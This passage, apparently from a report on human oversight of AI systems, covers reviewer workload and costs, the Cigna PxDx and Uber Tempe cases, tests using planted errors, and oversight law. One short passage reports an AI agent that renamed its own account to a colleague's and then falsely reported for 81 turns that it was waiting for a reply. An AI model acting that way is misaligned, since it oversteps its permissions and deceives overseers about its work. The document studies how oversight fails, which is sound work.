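The hit rate for new reviewers is an assumption, and none of the moderator studies measured detection. The example also leaves out how turnover affects the remaining reviewers. If two of the ten reviewers leave, the other eight must each check 500 drafts a day, and their time per draft falls from 72 seconds to 58. When two recruits arrive, they may handle only half the usual number and each need two hours of a colleague's time a day. The eight experienced reviewers then have 60 seconds per draft, so filling the vacancies barely helps them at first.

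With less time per draft, reviewers miss more errors and are under more strain, and they are the people the company most needs to keep. If another resigns, the remaining seven will have even less time. A manager who counts approved drafts would not notice these problems, because the team still clears 4,000 a day.

### What helps

None of these studies randomly assigned people to better working conditions, so the evidence for most remedies is indirect. The best-tested remedies deal with disturbing images. In experiments that Savio and colleagues cite, blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing them down. But moderators told UNI Global Union that they often turned blurring off because with it on, they couldn't label images precisely enough and fell behind on their targets. In another experiment, moderators were shown cute or awe-inspiring pictures during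 breaks, and the ones with more than two years' experience reported more stress.

Limits on daily exposure are a sensible precaution for anyone who handles disturbing material, given the results at Spence and DeMarco's company. They would not help the claims reviewer, so for that job the employer has to change the targets, the feedback or the way people work together.

Lowering targets is probably the best place to start, because targets can undermine the other measures. Current and former moderators at Telus, an outsourcing company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) that they had to use their break time to see a psychologist. One said that this was why nobody went. Telus says that it offers unlimited wellness breaks. At TaskUs, which held resilience sessions in paid time, attendance was 80% to 90%. An hour of paid support a week takes up 2.5% of a 40-hour week, and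 the organization must also pay the provider. Using an outside provider that reports nothing about individuals to management would also ease some of the worry about confidentiality. But counseling does not lower the targets, so it is a poor substitute for doing so.

Contact with colleagues is inexpensive, and some evidence suggests it helps. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, participants who had told more people about their work had fewer symptoms of depression, as did those who felt more connected to others. Strict confidentiality agreements may therefore do harm. The tutors were already sharing interesting conversations privately before they had a page for it. In the claims office, half an hour a week to discuss difficult drafts would also help reviewers agree on what counts as an error.

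Reviewers also need to know what happens to their corrections. The team that maintains the AI could send them a monthly note listing the mistakes they reported, which ones it fixed and which it decided to leave. The tutor study suggests that people care what happens to their corrections, though it can't show whether knowing would make them stay longer. The BCG survey found less brain fry where managers gave training and support with AI tools, but those managers may also run better workplaces in general.

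A company with several review teams could test such changes by giving a randomly chosen half of the teams a lower quota or the monthly note six months before the others, then comparing resignations, sick days and hit rates on planted errors. Resignations are rare enough that a small office would need a long time to see a difference in them, but a difference in hit rates could appear within weeks.

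## Backup staff and the full cost of a working overseer

Breaks, practice and shorter watches take an overseer away from the work, so somebody else has to cover. The insurance company can close its claims office at night, but a company whose AI runs a live system may need someone on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering that position takes 4.2 people if each works 40 hours and spends all of them watching. Employees also take leave, fall ill and attend training. If each is available for 80% of paid time, the position takes 5.25 people. If they can watch attentively for only half of that time, it takes 10.5.

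| Time each person spends watching | People per seat | Yearly pay at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 paid hours | 4.2 | $524,000 |
| 80% of paid hours | 5.25 | $655,000 |
| 40% of paid hours | 10.5 | $1,310,000 |

Overseers who spend half of their available hours watching the AI can spend the rest on other work, such as rechecking old cases, so the pay for those hours need not be wasted.

Regulators in older industries set some of these numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on every shift. At 5.25 people per seat, filling those four seats takes 21 people. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority normally requires air traffic controllers to take at least 30 minutes of breaks for every two hours on duty at their position. A controller on that schedule is at the position for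 80% of the shift, so each seat needs about 6.6 people instead of 5.25.

An organization without enough people can hide the gap with overtime. In 2023 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that 20 of 26 critical air traffic facilities had less than 85% of the staff they were supposed to have. The center that handles approaches to New York's airports had 54%. Controllers were working mandatory overtime and six-day weeks. A 48-hour week cuts the number of people needed to fill each seat from 5.25 to about 4.4, so the schedule looks full, but the people working it are more tired.

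An overseer who works alone can also stop doing the job without anyone noticing, even when every shift is filled. One night in March 2011, the only controller on duty in the tower at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, fell asleep, and two airliners landed without any contact with the tower. The government then ordered a second controller onto the overnight shift. Adding one person for eight hours every night takes 1.75 more employees if each is available for 80% of their paid hours.

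The claims office needs only 1.25 people per seat because it works a 40-hour week. It can employ 12 or 13 reviewers if it has ten seats, but if it has only one, it can't easily hire a quarter-time reviewer, so the backup will probably be a colleague who rarely reviews drafts and is out of practice.

### Handovers and slack

When the overseer changes, the new one may not know what the last one knew. This matters little for the claims reviewer, because each file contains most of what a colleague needs. Someone who takes over a group of running AI agents has to learn what each is doing, which actions are waiting for approval and what the previous overseer found suspicious.

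The best evidence that better handovers prevent errors comes from hospitals. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine hospitals that had taught junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard format. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient, as they had before. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed to the declines.

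Shorter watches protect attention but add handovers. With three shifts a day and a 15-minute overlap at each change, a seat needs 5.25 extra hours of work a week. If overseers instead change over every hour with a five-minute overlap, it needs 14 extra hours a week, almost half of one person's available time.

A team also needs spare time, or slack, because work doesn't arrive evenly. Suppose difficult claims reach a specialist at random and take ten minutes each on average. If handling times also vary at random, the average wait before the specialist starts on a claim is

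10 minutes × (share of time busy) / (1 − share of time busy)

When a specialist is busy half the time, claims wait ten minutes on average. At 80% the wait is 40 minutes, at 90% an hour and a half, and at 95% over three hours. At 100% the queue grows without limit, because the specialist has no spare time to make up for quiet hours.

The value of slack is easier to see during a surge. Suppose the team of ten normally receives 4,000 drafts a day, and a storm raises this to 4,800 for five days. If the team can review 4,200 a day, it falls 3,000 drafts behind and needs 15 more working days to catch up. If it can review 4,400, it falls 2,000 behind and needs five more days. With no slack, it would never catch up unless it worked overtime or checked less carefully. Hiring during the surge won't help much, because new reviewers need training first.

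### How much time people spend supervising AI

Many organizations already pay for supervision without assigning anyone to it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied staff at their own company and used the term "meta-work" for activities such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) dates the rise to between fall 2025 and spring 2026.

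The 22% is a share of sessions, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, gives it as a share of employees' time. If sessions took up half of the week and were all equally long, 22% of sessions would be 11% of working time. Meta-work is also broader than oversight. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) gives writing specifications for runs with several agents as one example. A count of sessions would also leave out time a person spends reading an agent's code in another program.

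Anthropic also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. Reading everything one engineer's agents write would therefore take more than ten people working full time. Much of it may not need reading, but someone still has to decide what to read.

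Waiting for a person took up about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, and then a company has no reason to hurry its reviewers just to keep agents working. The Guardian quoted outside researchers who questioned the motives behind the study, which came out when Anthropic was expected to go public soon.

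*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia about "botsitting", its term for the work of making AI usable. The workers averaged 6.4 hours of botsitting a week, or 37% of their time on AI.

| Part of botsitting | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Supervising outputs | 2.2 |
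| Finding and fixing the AI's mistakes | 1.7 |
| Other, such as switching between tools | 0.2 |

Only the 2.2 hours spent supervising outputs come close to what an overseer would do. At $60 an hour, they cost $132 a week per worker. These workers were checking AI they used themselves, and estimated the hours from memory. The sample leaned towards senior staff and heavy users of AI. Glean, which published the survey, sells an AI platform for workplaces, so it may gain from the finding that people waste time giving AI tools information.

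The same workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Allwork.Space's *AI Botsitting Cuts Worker Productivity Gains By More Than Half* (2026) subtracts botsitting time from that saving in its headline. This is right only if workers had not already deducted botsitting from their estimates. Both figures also reflect the checking people do now, which may be much less than careful checking would take.

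### What one review costs and what it is worth

The reviewer in the original claims example spent 72 seconds on each draft and caught 75% of the errors when one draft in 20 was wrong. Suppose that the AI has improved to an error rate of 1%, and that catching 75% of these rarer errors takes four minutes a draft. At $60 an hour, the review costs $4.00. It is worth paying for when

error rate × hit rate × loss avoided per error caught > cost of the review

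If an uncaught error costs $500, the left side is 0.01 × 0.75 × $500, or $3.75. The review loses 25 cents per draft.

Even this makes review look more worthwhile than it is, because $4.00 covers only the minutes spent reading. The company pays the reviewer for 2,080 hours a year, and at 80% availability the reviewer works 1,664 of them. A rule like the one for reactor operators, requiring 56 hours of practice a quarter, leaves 1,440 hours, enough to check 21,600 drafts. The table adds the other costs, using invented but plausible figures.

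| Cost | Added per draft | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Four minutes of pay | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Leave, illness and other time away | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Practice without the AI | $0.78 | $5.78 |
| Turnover: $20,000 to replace a reviewer every two years | $0.46 | $6.24 |
| Planted errors in 2% of drafts, with a $5 bonus per catch | $0.22 | $6.46 |
| False alarms: 5% of correct drafts, ten minutes each to recheck | $0.50 | $6.96 |

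The full cost is almost three quarters higher than the cost of the reviewer's minutes alone. An uncaught error has to cost about $930, instead of $533, for the review to pay for itself. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would have to cost about $9,300, even if the reviewer still caught 75% of errors and needed no larger bonus to keep checking. The evidence on rare errors and on incentives makes both assumptions doubtful.

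Many office errors cost far less than that. Workers in Hinds and colleagues' survey said cleaning up a piece of bad AI-assisted work took them about 20 minutes, which costs $20. A four-minute review that costs $4 and catches 75% of these errors saves money only if more than about 27% of the AI's outputs are wrong.

A quicker review can be better value. If reviewers caught half of the errors in 72 seconds, the review would cost $1.20 in pay and be worth $2.50. The remaining 168 seconds would cost $2.80 and be worth $1.25. But a manager could use this argument to justify any quota, so the company would first have to measure how many errors reviewers catch at each speed.

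The result also depends on whose losses count. When the AI wrongly refuses a claim, the company may lose nothing while the customer may lose thousands of dollars. A company that counts only its own losses will review too little from the customer's point of view, which is one reason for laws that require oversight. Where the law requires a reviewer, the calculation can still help a company decide how much time to give the reviewer and which drafts need the most attention.

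### Rare, very large losses

The calculation so far assumes that every error costs $500. Suppose instead that one error in 100 costs $100,000, perhaps because it leads to a lawsuit, and the other 99 still cost $500 each. The average loss per error rises to $1,495, and the review is worth $11.21 a draft. It is now worth more than its full cost of $6.96, which it was not when every error cost $500.

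A company can easily overlook that error. At an error rate of 1%, it occurs once in 10,000 drafts, so a reviewer who checks 21,600 a year would encounter about two. In five months out of six, that reviewer's drafts would contain none. A company that estimated its average loss from one month of records would probably get $500 and cancel the review.

The hit rate for expensive errors matters just as much. If the reviewer catches 75% of ordinary errors but only 20% of the $100,000 ones, the review is worth $5.71 and no longer covers its cost. This could happen if the ordinary errors are misplaced decimal points and the expensive ones are invented policy clauses that look genuine. The overall hit rate would still be above 74%, so the problem would be easy to miss. A company that reviews drafts mainly to prevent disasters should therefore test its reviewers on errors that could cause one.

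The same reasoning applies by the year to a seat staffed around the clock. Keeping overseers on a live system at $655,000 a year pays for itself if they prevent one $10 million accident about every 15 years. A few years of experience are too few to check such a figure. The calculation also assumes that a certain yearly cost and an occasional disaster are equally bad if they average the same. A company that one accident could bankrupt has reason to pay more than the average loss, as people do when they buy insurance.

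### Do people improve on the AI?

The break-even test assumes that a reviewer improves the final results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested a related assumption by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

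On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On another task in that experiment, classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, staff are least likely to improve an AI's results when the company installed it because it outperforms them.

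The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose among set options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, though that could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference.

Later work on generative AI has mostly confirmed the main result. In one trial described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), doctors had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two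 alone.

The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the labor, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of this, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 analysis, but not in the 2024 one. Neither pattern proves a cause, because experiments that divided the labor may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

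Most of these experiments measured average performance when a person received advice and then made a decision. An overseer's job is to stop a few harmful errors, and a person who slightly lowers the average could still prevent a disaster, so the experiments don't settle whether oversight works. They do show that the company should compare its results after review with what the AI would have achieved alone. If it compares them with what its staff achieved before they had AI, the review will look useful even when it does harm.

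### Reviewing fewer items

A simple way to divide the work is to have people review only the drafts where an error would cost the most. Suppose an error would cost $4,100 in any of 40 of the day's 400 drafts, and $100 in any of the other 360. The average potential loss per draft is still $500.

| Drafts reviewed each day | Losses prevented | Full cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | $1,500 | $2,784 | −$1,284 |
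| The 40 with high stakes | $1,230 | $278 | +$952 |

Reviewing a tenth of the drafts prevents more than four fifths of the losses. But the company has to know in advance which drafts have high stakes, and the amount of a claim may be a poor guide. Refusing a $100 claim can start a lawsuit, and a fraudster can split one large claim into several small ones. A small sum may also matter a great deal to a customer who needs it.

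The company can check a random sample of the rest. Carefully rechecking 20 drafts a day costs $139 at the full rate. Sampling misses almost all errors, but it shows whether the AI has become worse. Suppose the company investigates whenever the week's 100 sampled drafts contain four or more errors. At the usual error rate of 1%, that would happen by chance about once a year. If an update raised the rate to 5%, the company would notice in the first week about three times out of four. About 100 wrong decisions would still have gone out that week, so sampling suits errors that the company can accept and correct later.

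Making actions reversible reduces the average loss from a mistake. If the company holds each payment for two days and can cheaply undo 60% of the wrong ones in that time, the average loss falls from $500 to $200, and the value of reviewing a draft falls from $3.75 to $1.50. The hold makes honest customers wait two days, though, and it helps only if someone looks at the payments or complains about them, which a customer who believes a wrong refusal won't do.

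Undoing an AI agent's work is harder, because the agent may have acted on other systems. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. They also describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague a question. It changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have left the account with the wrong name.

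The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later. A person with time for one check may therefore do more good by reading the agent's plan and first steps than by reading the finished work, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

A second automated checker can reduce the number of drafts that people read. When 1% of drafts are wrong, the detector described earlier flags 59 of every 1,000, and 9.5 of those are real errors. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors they read, reviewing only the flagged drafts costs about $400 and prevents about $3,560 in losses, while reviewing all 1,000 costs about $6,960 and prevents $3,750.

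This calculation assumes that the reviewer is as good at judging flagged errors as any others. That kind of assumption can fail when the checker instead corrects errors by itself and a person reads everything that remains. Suppose 80% of errors are easy and 20% are hard, and the reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, which gives the usual hit rate of 75%. If the checker removes all the easy errors, the error rate falls to 0.2% and the reviewer's hit rate to 15%, so reading a draft is now worth 15 cents. The company should then stop paying for that review and look for a person or a checker that can catch the hard errors. A checker built on the same model as the AI may be a poor choice, because it could share the AI's mistakes.

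## How to tell when oversight has become nominal

A review can also stop working without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose the claims reviewer starts with 90 drafts a day. A careful check takes four minutes, and the reviewer has six hours a day for checking after breaks, meetings and practice, which is just enough for all 90.

Then the business grows. The reviewer receives 200 drafts a day and later 400, so the time for each falls from four minutes to 108 seconds and then to 54. A manager who finds the overrides inconsistent asks for a written reason for each one. If the reviewer flags 34 drafts a day and spends five minutes explaining each, that takes 170 minutes and leaves less than half a minute to read each draft. The reviewer can regain that time by flagging fewer drafts, so the override rate (the share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects) falls. The manager concludes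 that the AI has improved and reassigns the colleague who used to do a second check on large claims.

The records show no problem, because no backlog builds up and output per reviewer rises. The company would see the same figures if the AI had improved. Each change makes the next one easier to defend, because a low override rate seems to justify a higher quota.

### The capacity check

Anyone who knows the workload can test whether careful review is even possible:

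reviewers needed = items per day × minutes per careful check / minutes each reviewer has

Reviewing 400 drafts at four minutes each takes 26.7 hours. A reviewer with six hours has 54 seconds per draft, and the office needs 4.4 such reviewers to give each draft the full four minutes.

The four-minute figure is the least certain number. A manager who takes it from the current average will always find that staff have enough time, because staff have already adjusted their pace to the quota. The company should instead measure how many known errors staff catch at different speeds.

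If an office fails this check, its reviewers can't be reviewing every item carefully, but passing doesn't show that they are, because a reviewer with four minutes for each draft can still approve it in two seconds.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing them for four minutes each would have taken almost four years of full-time work.

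The system, called PxDx, is much simpler than modern AI. It checks each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it and flags mismatches. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took about ten seconds to sign 50. Cigna also tracked how fast its doctors cleared these cases and sent them the results in monthly scorecards.

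Cigna's doctors' review was nominal from the start, whereas the reviewer in the claims example slid into it gradually. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said having doctors check each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so a real review would have cost more than it saved.

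Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. A physician in Maryland did appeal after the company refused to pay $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. ProPublica also reported on a letter to Cigna in which Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but that rate was for certain refusals to approve treatment in advance, which are a different kind of decision.

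Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care. But Cigna's target for deciding whether to approve treatments in advance also suggests time pressure. ProPublica reported that the company's dashboards allowed four minutes for each decision, and that medical directors complained they could not do a good job in that time.

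Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the company argued that its doctors did so when they used PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects this argument. The judge held that the promise did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courts assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true when ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

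The plaintiffs also lost several points. Cigna produced evidence that three of the six had never had a claim denied through PxDx. The judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but allowed them to amend those claims. In its answer to the remaining claims, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

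The case has not reached trial. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### The lone operator in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An automated system was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes what went wrong in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

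The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take control. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The car therefore depended on the operator to prevent the crash.

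The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

Until the fall of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague in the car who might notice them using a phone.

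Each car also had a camera that filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber kept records only of the violations it found. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it retrained nine and fired nine. The operator in the crash had a clean disciplinary record, but investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed her recordings.

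Earlier on the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight while passing the place where the crash later happened. Oversight was already nominal then, but nobody noticed because nothing went wrong. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber could have taken all of these measures before the crash, although it would have had to run fewer cars or hire more people.

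### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak supervision, poor risk assessment and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The board doesn't assign legal blame, but prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

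The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the person closest to the failure takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

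Tempe fits this description only in part. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a specialist in human error, argues that the NTSB was wrong to name the operator as the probable cause, because 72 routine trips around the test route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable. In this view, a term such as "automation complacency" blames the person's state of mind instead of the job. Research on monitoring supports the claim that attention would decline, but it does not show that streaming a television show was inevitable, and an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. She can be responsible for choosing to stream the show while Uber is responsible for designing a job that made such choices likely and then failing to check for them.

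A doctor who denies 121,000 claims in two months fits Elish's description better. The doctor's name is on the letter, but nobody could make a separate medical judgment on almost 3,000 claims a working day. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Blame doesn't always fall on the person who signed, though. In the Cigna case, the patients sued the company rather than its doctors.

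### Why the usual indicators mislead

Managers often judge oversight by the override rate because software records it automatically. In each row of the table, the reviewer overrides 8 of 400 drafts, or 2%.

| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts overridden | Correct drafts overridden | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, attentive reviewer | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Worse AI, reviewer who flags only glaring cases | 20 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
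| Worse AI, reviewer who picks drafts at random | 20 | 0 or 1 | 7 or 8 | 19 or 20 |

A target for overrides would not help, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting a few drafts at random. Changes in the override rate are more informative. If the AI starts making more errors after an update and the rate stays the same, the reviewers have probably not noticed. This check only works if the company knows from some other source that the AI got worse.

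Review time is a little more useful, because a very short time can rule out careful reading. Nobody can judge a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times don't show whether the reviewer read carefully. A reviewer may leave a draft open while answering email, and the English mammogram readers described earlier sped up during a session but still detected as many cancers. An average can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each of 40 difficult drafts and six seconds on each of the other 360 still averages 53 seconds.

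High agreement between reviewers may mean that both are right, or that both follow the AI. Two reviewers who each reject 2% of drafts at random will agree on about 96% of them. Statisticians can correct for chance agreement, but the correction can't separate shared skill from shared deference to the AI. Agreement is stronger evidence of skill when each reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's or the other reviewer's.

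Complaints undercount errors too. If 5% of people appeal when they are wrongly refused, 100 wrong refusals lead to five appeals. Customers the company overpays have even less reason to get in touch.

### Testing with known errors

An organization can learn more by giving reviewers cases whose right answers it already knows. In a procedure Gan and Gan propose, the organization first specifies which errors reviewers must catch. It then tests the reviewers on cases they haven't seen, and has independent experts establish the correct answers. If real errors are too rare, it plants known ones. It counts false alarms as well as the errors reviewers catch.

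Reviewers take the test both with and without their usual automated help. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an automated checker scores how likely each draft is to be wrong. The reviewers have a d′ of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. Independent evidence adds in units of d′ squared, so the checker contributes 2.993² − 1.645², or about 6.25. The organization also gets a d′ squared of 6.25 when it tests the checker alone on the same cases, so the reviewers are making full use of the checker.

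If the reviewers reached a d′ of only 2.5 with the checker, the checker would be contributing about 3.5 of a possible 6.25. The reviewers might be following its mistakes, or they might already notice many of the errors it finds. The test can't separate these causes, but it shows the size of the loss. It also gives the organization an early warning if the checker gets worse.

A test with more cases can detect smaller changes in d′. With 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones, the estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. For a reviewer whose true d′ is 2.32, about 95% of such tests would give an estimate between 1.8 and 2.8. That is precise enough to distinguish this reviewer from the testers in Anthropic's experiment, whose d′ was about 0.8, but not to reliably detect a drop to 2.00, the result of the reviewer approving one draft in five unread. Using 400 correct cases instead of 100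 reduces the standard error to about 0.16.

Measuring a reviewer's skill precisely takes a few hundred cases, but finding out whether the reviewer has stopped reading altogether takes far fewer. Someone who catches 75% of errors would miss five planted errors in a row only about once in a thousand times, so this check may take less than a day.

An announced test in a quiet room measures whether reviewers can catch errors, while errors planted in the normal queue measure how often they do so at their usual pace. If reviewers do well on the announced test but badly in the queue, the likely causes are workload, attention or incentives, and more training won't help much. If they do badly on both, they may lack the skill or information they need.

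Spotting an error counts only if the reviewer's rejection stops it. The company should therefore follow a sample of real rejections to see whether the decision changed before it took effect.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Andrews notes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that for some uses of biometric identification, two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

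The Act does not set a maximum workload or a minimum hit rate. Gan and Gan point out that it also leaves open how overseers keep their competence when the AI does the routine work. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not claims handling, so the claims office may fall outside it.

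Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Regulators say that a token human review doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Courts have applied the rule to companies that said people made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not shown its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts. Neither court set a threshold for how much a person must do.

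Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to weigh the AI's recommendation and to be able to go against it. Its guidance says that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since added the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to the statute. Reviewers may routinely agree only because the AI is good, so whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what counts as proof of genuine assessment. The guidance sets no threshold, but a test of whether reviewers detect errors would be better proof than a log of their approvals.

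California's privacy regulations are more specific. A decision counts as human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use AI for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. A separate California law allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and since 2025 it has covered AI explicitly. Neither rule specifies how long a review should take or how many errors a reviewer should catch. The judge in the Cigna case thought 1.2 seconds was too short for oversight, but did not have to decide how much time would be enough.

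All these rules deal mainly with authority, knowledge and procedure, which a regulator can check from documents. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that the law can guarantee reviewers the chance to intervene but not the ability to judge when intervention is needed. It proposes requiring organizations to demonstrate that their reviewers can override the system.

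### Do oversight rules legitimize bad systems?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Green thinks many of these policies do harm. They give false reassurance, which lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will check the results, and they shift responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the people who operate it.

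Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review and contest these arguments.

One reply is that failures under bad conditions don't prove that oversight must fail. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions describe what overseers need, and employers can supply most of it. This fairly answers the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about the law. If a rule requires competence and authority but no test of the result, an organization can still claim oversight it doesn't have.

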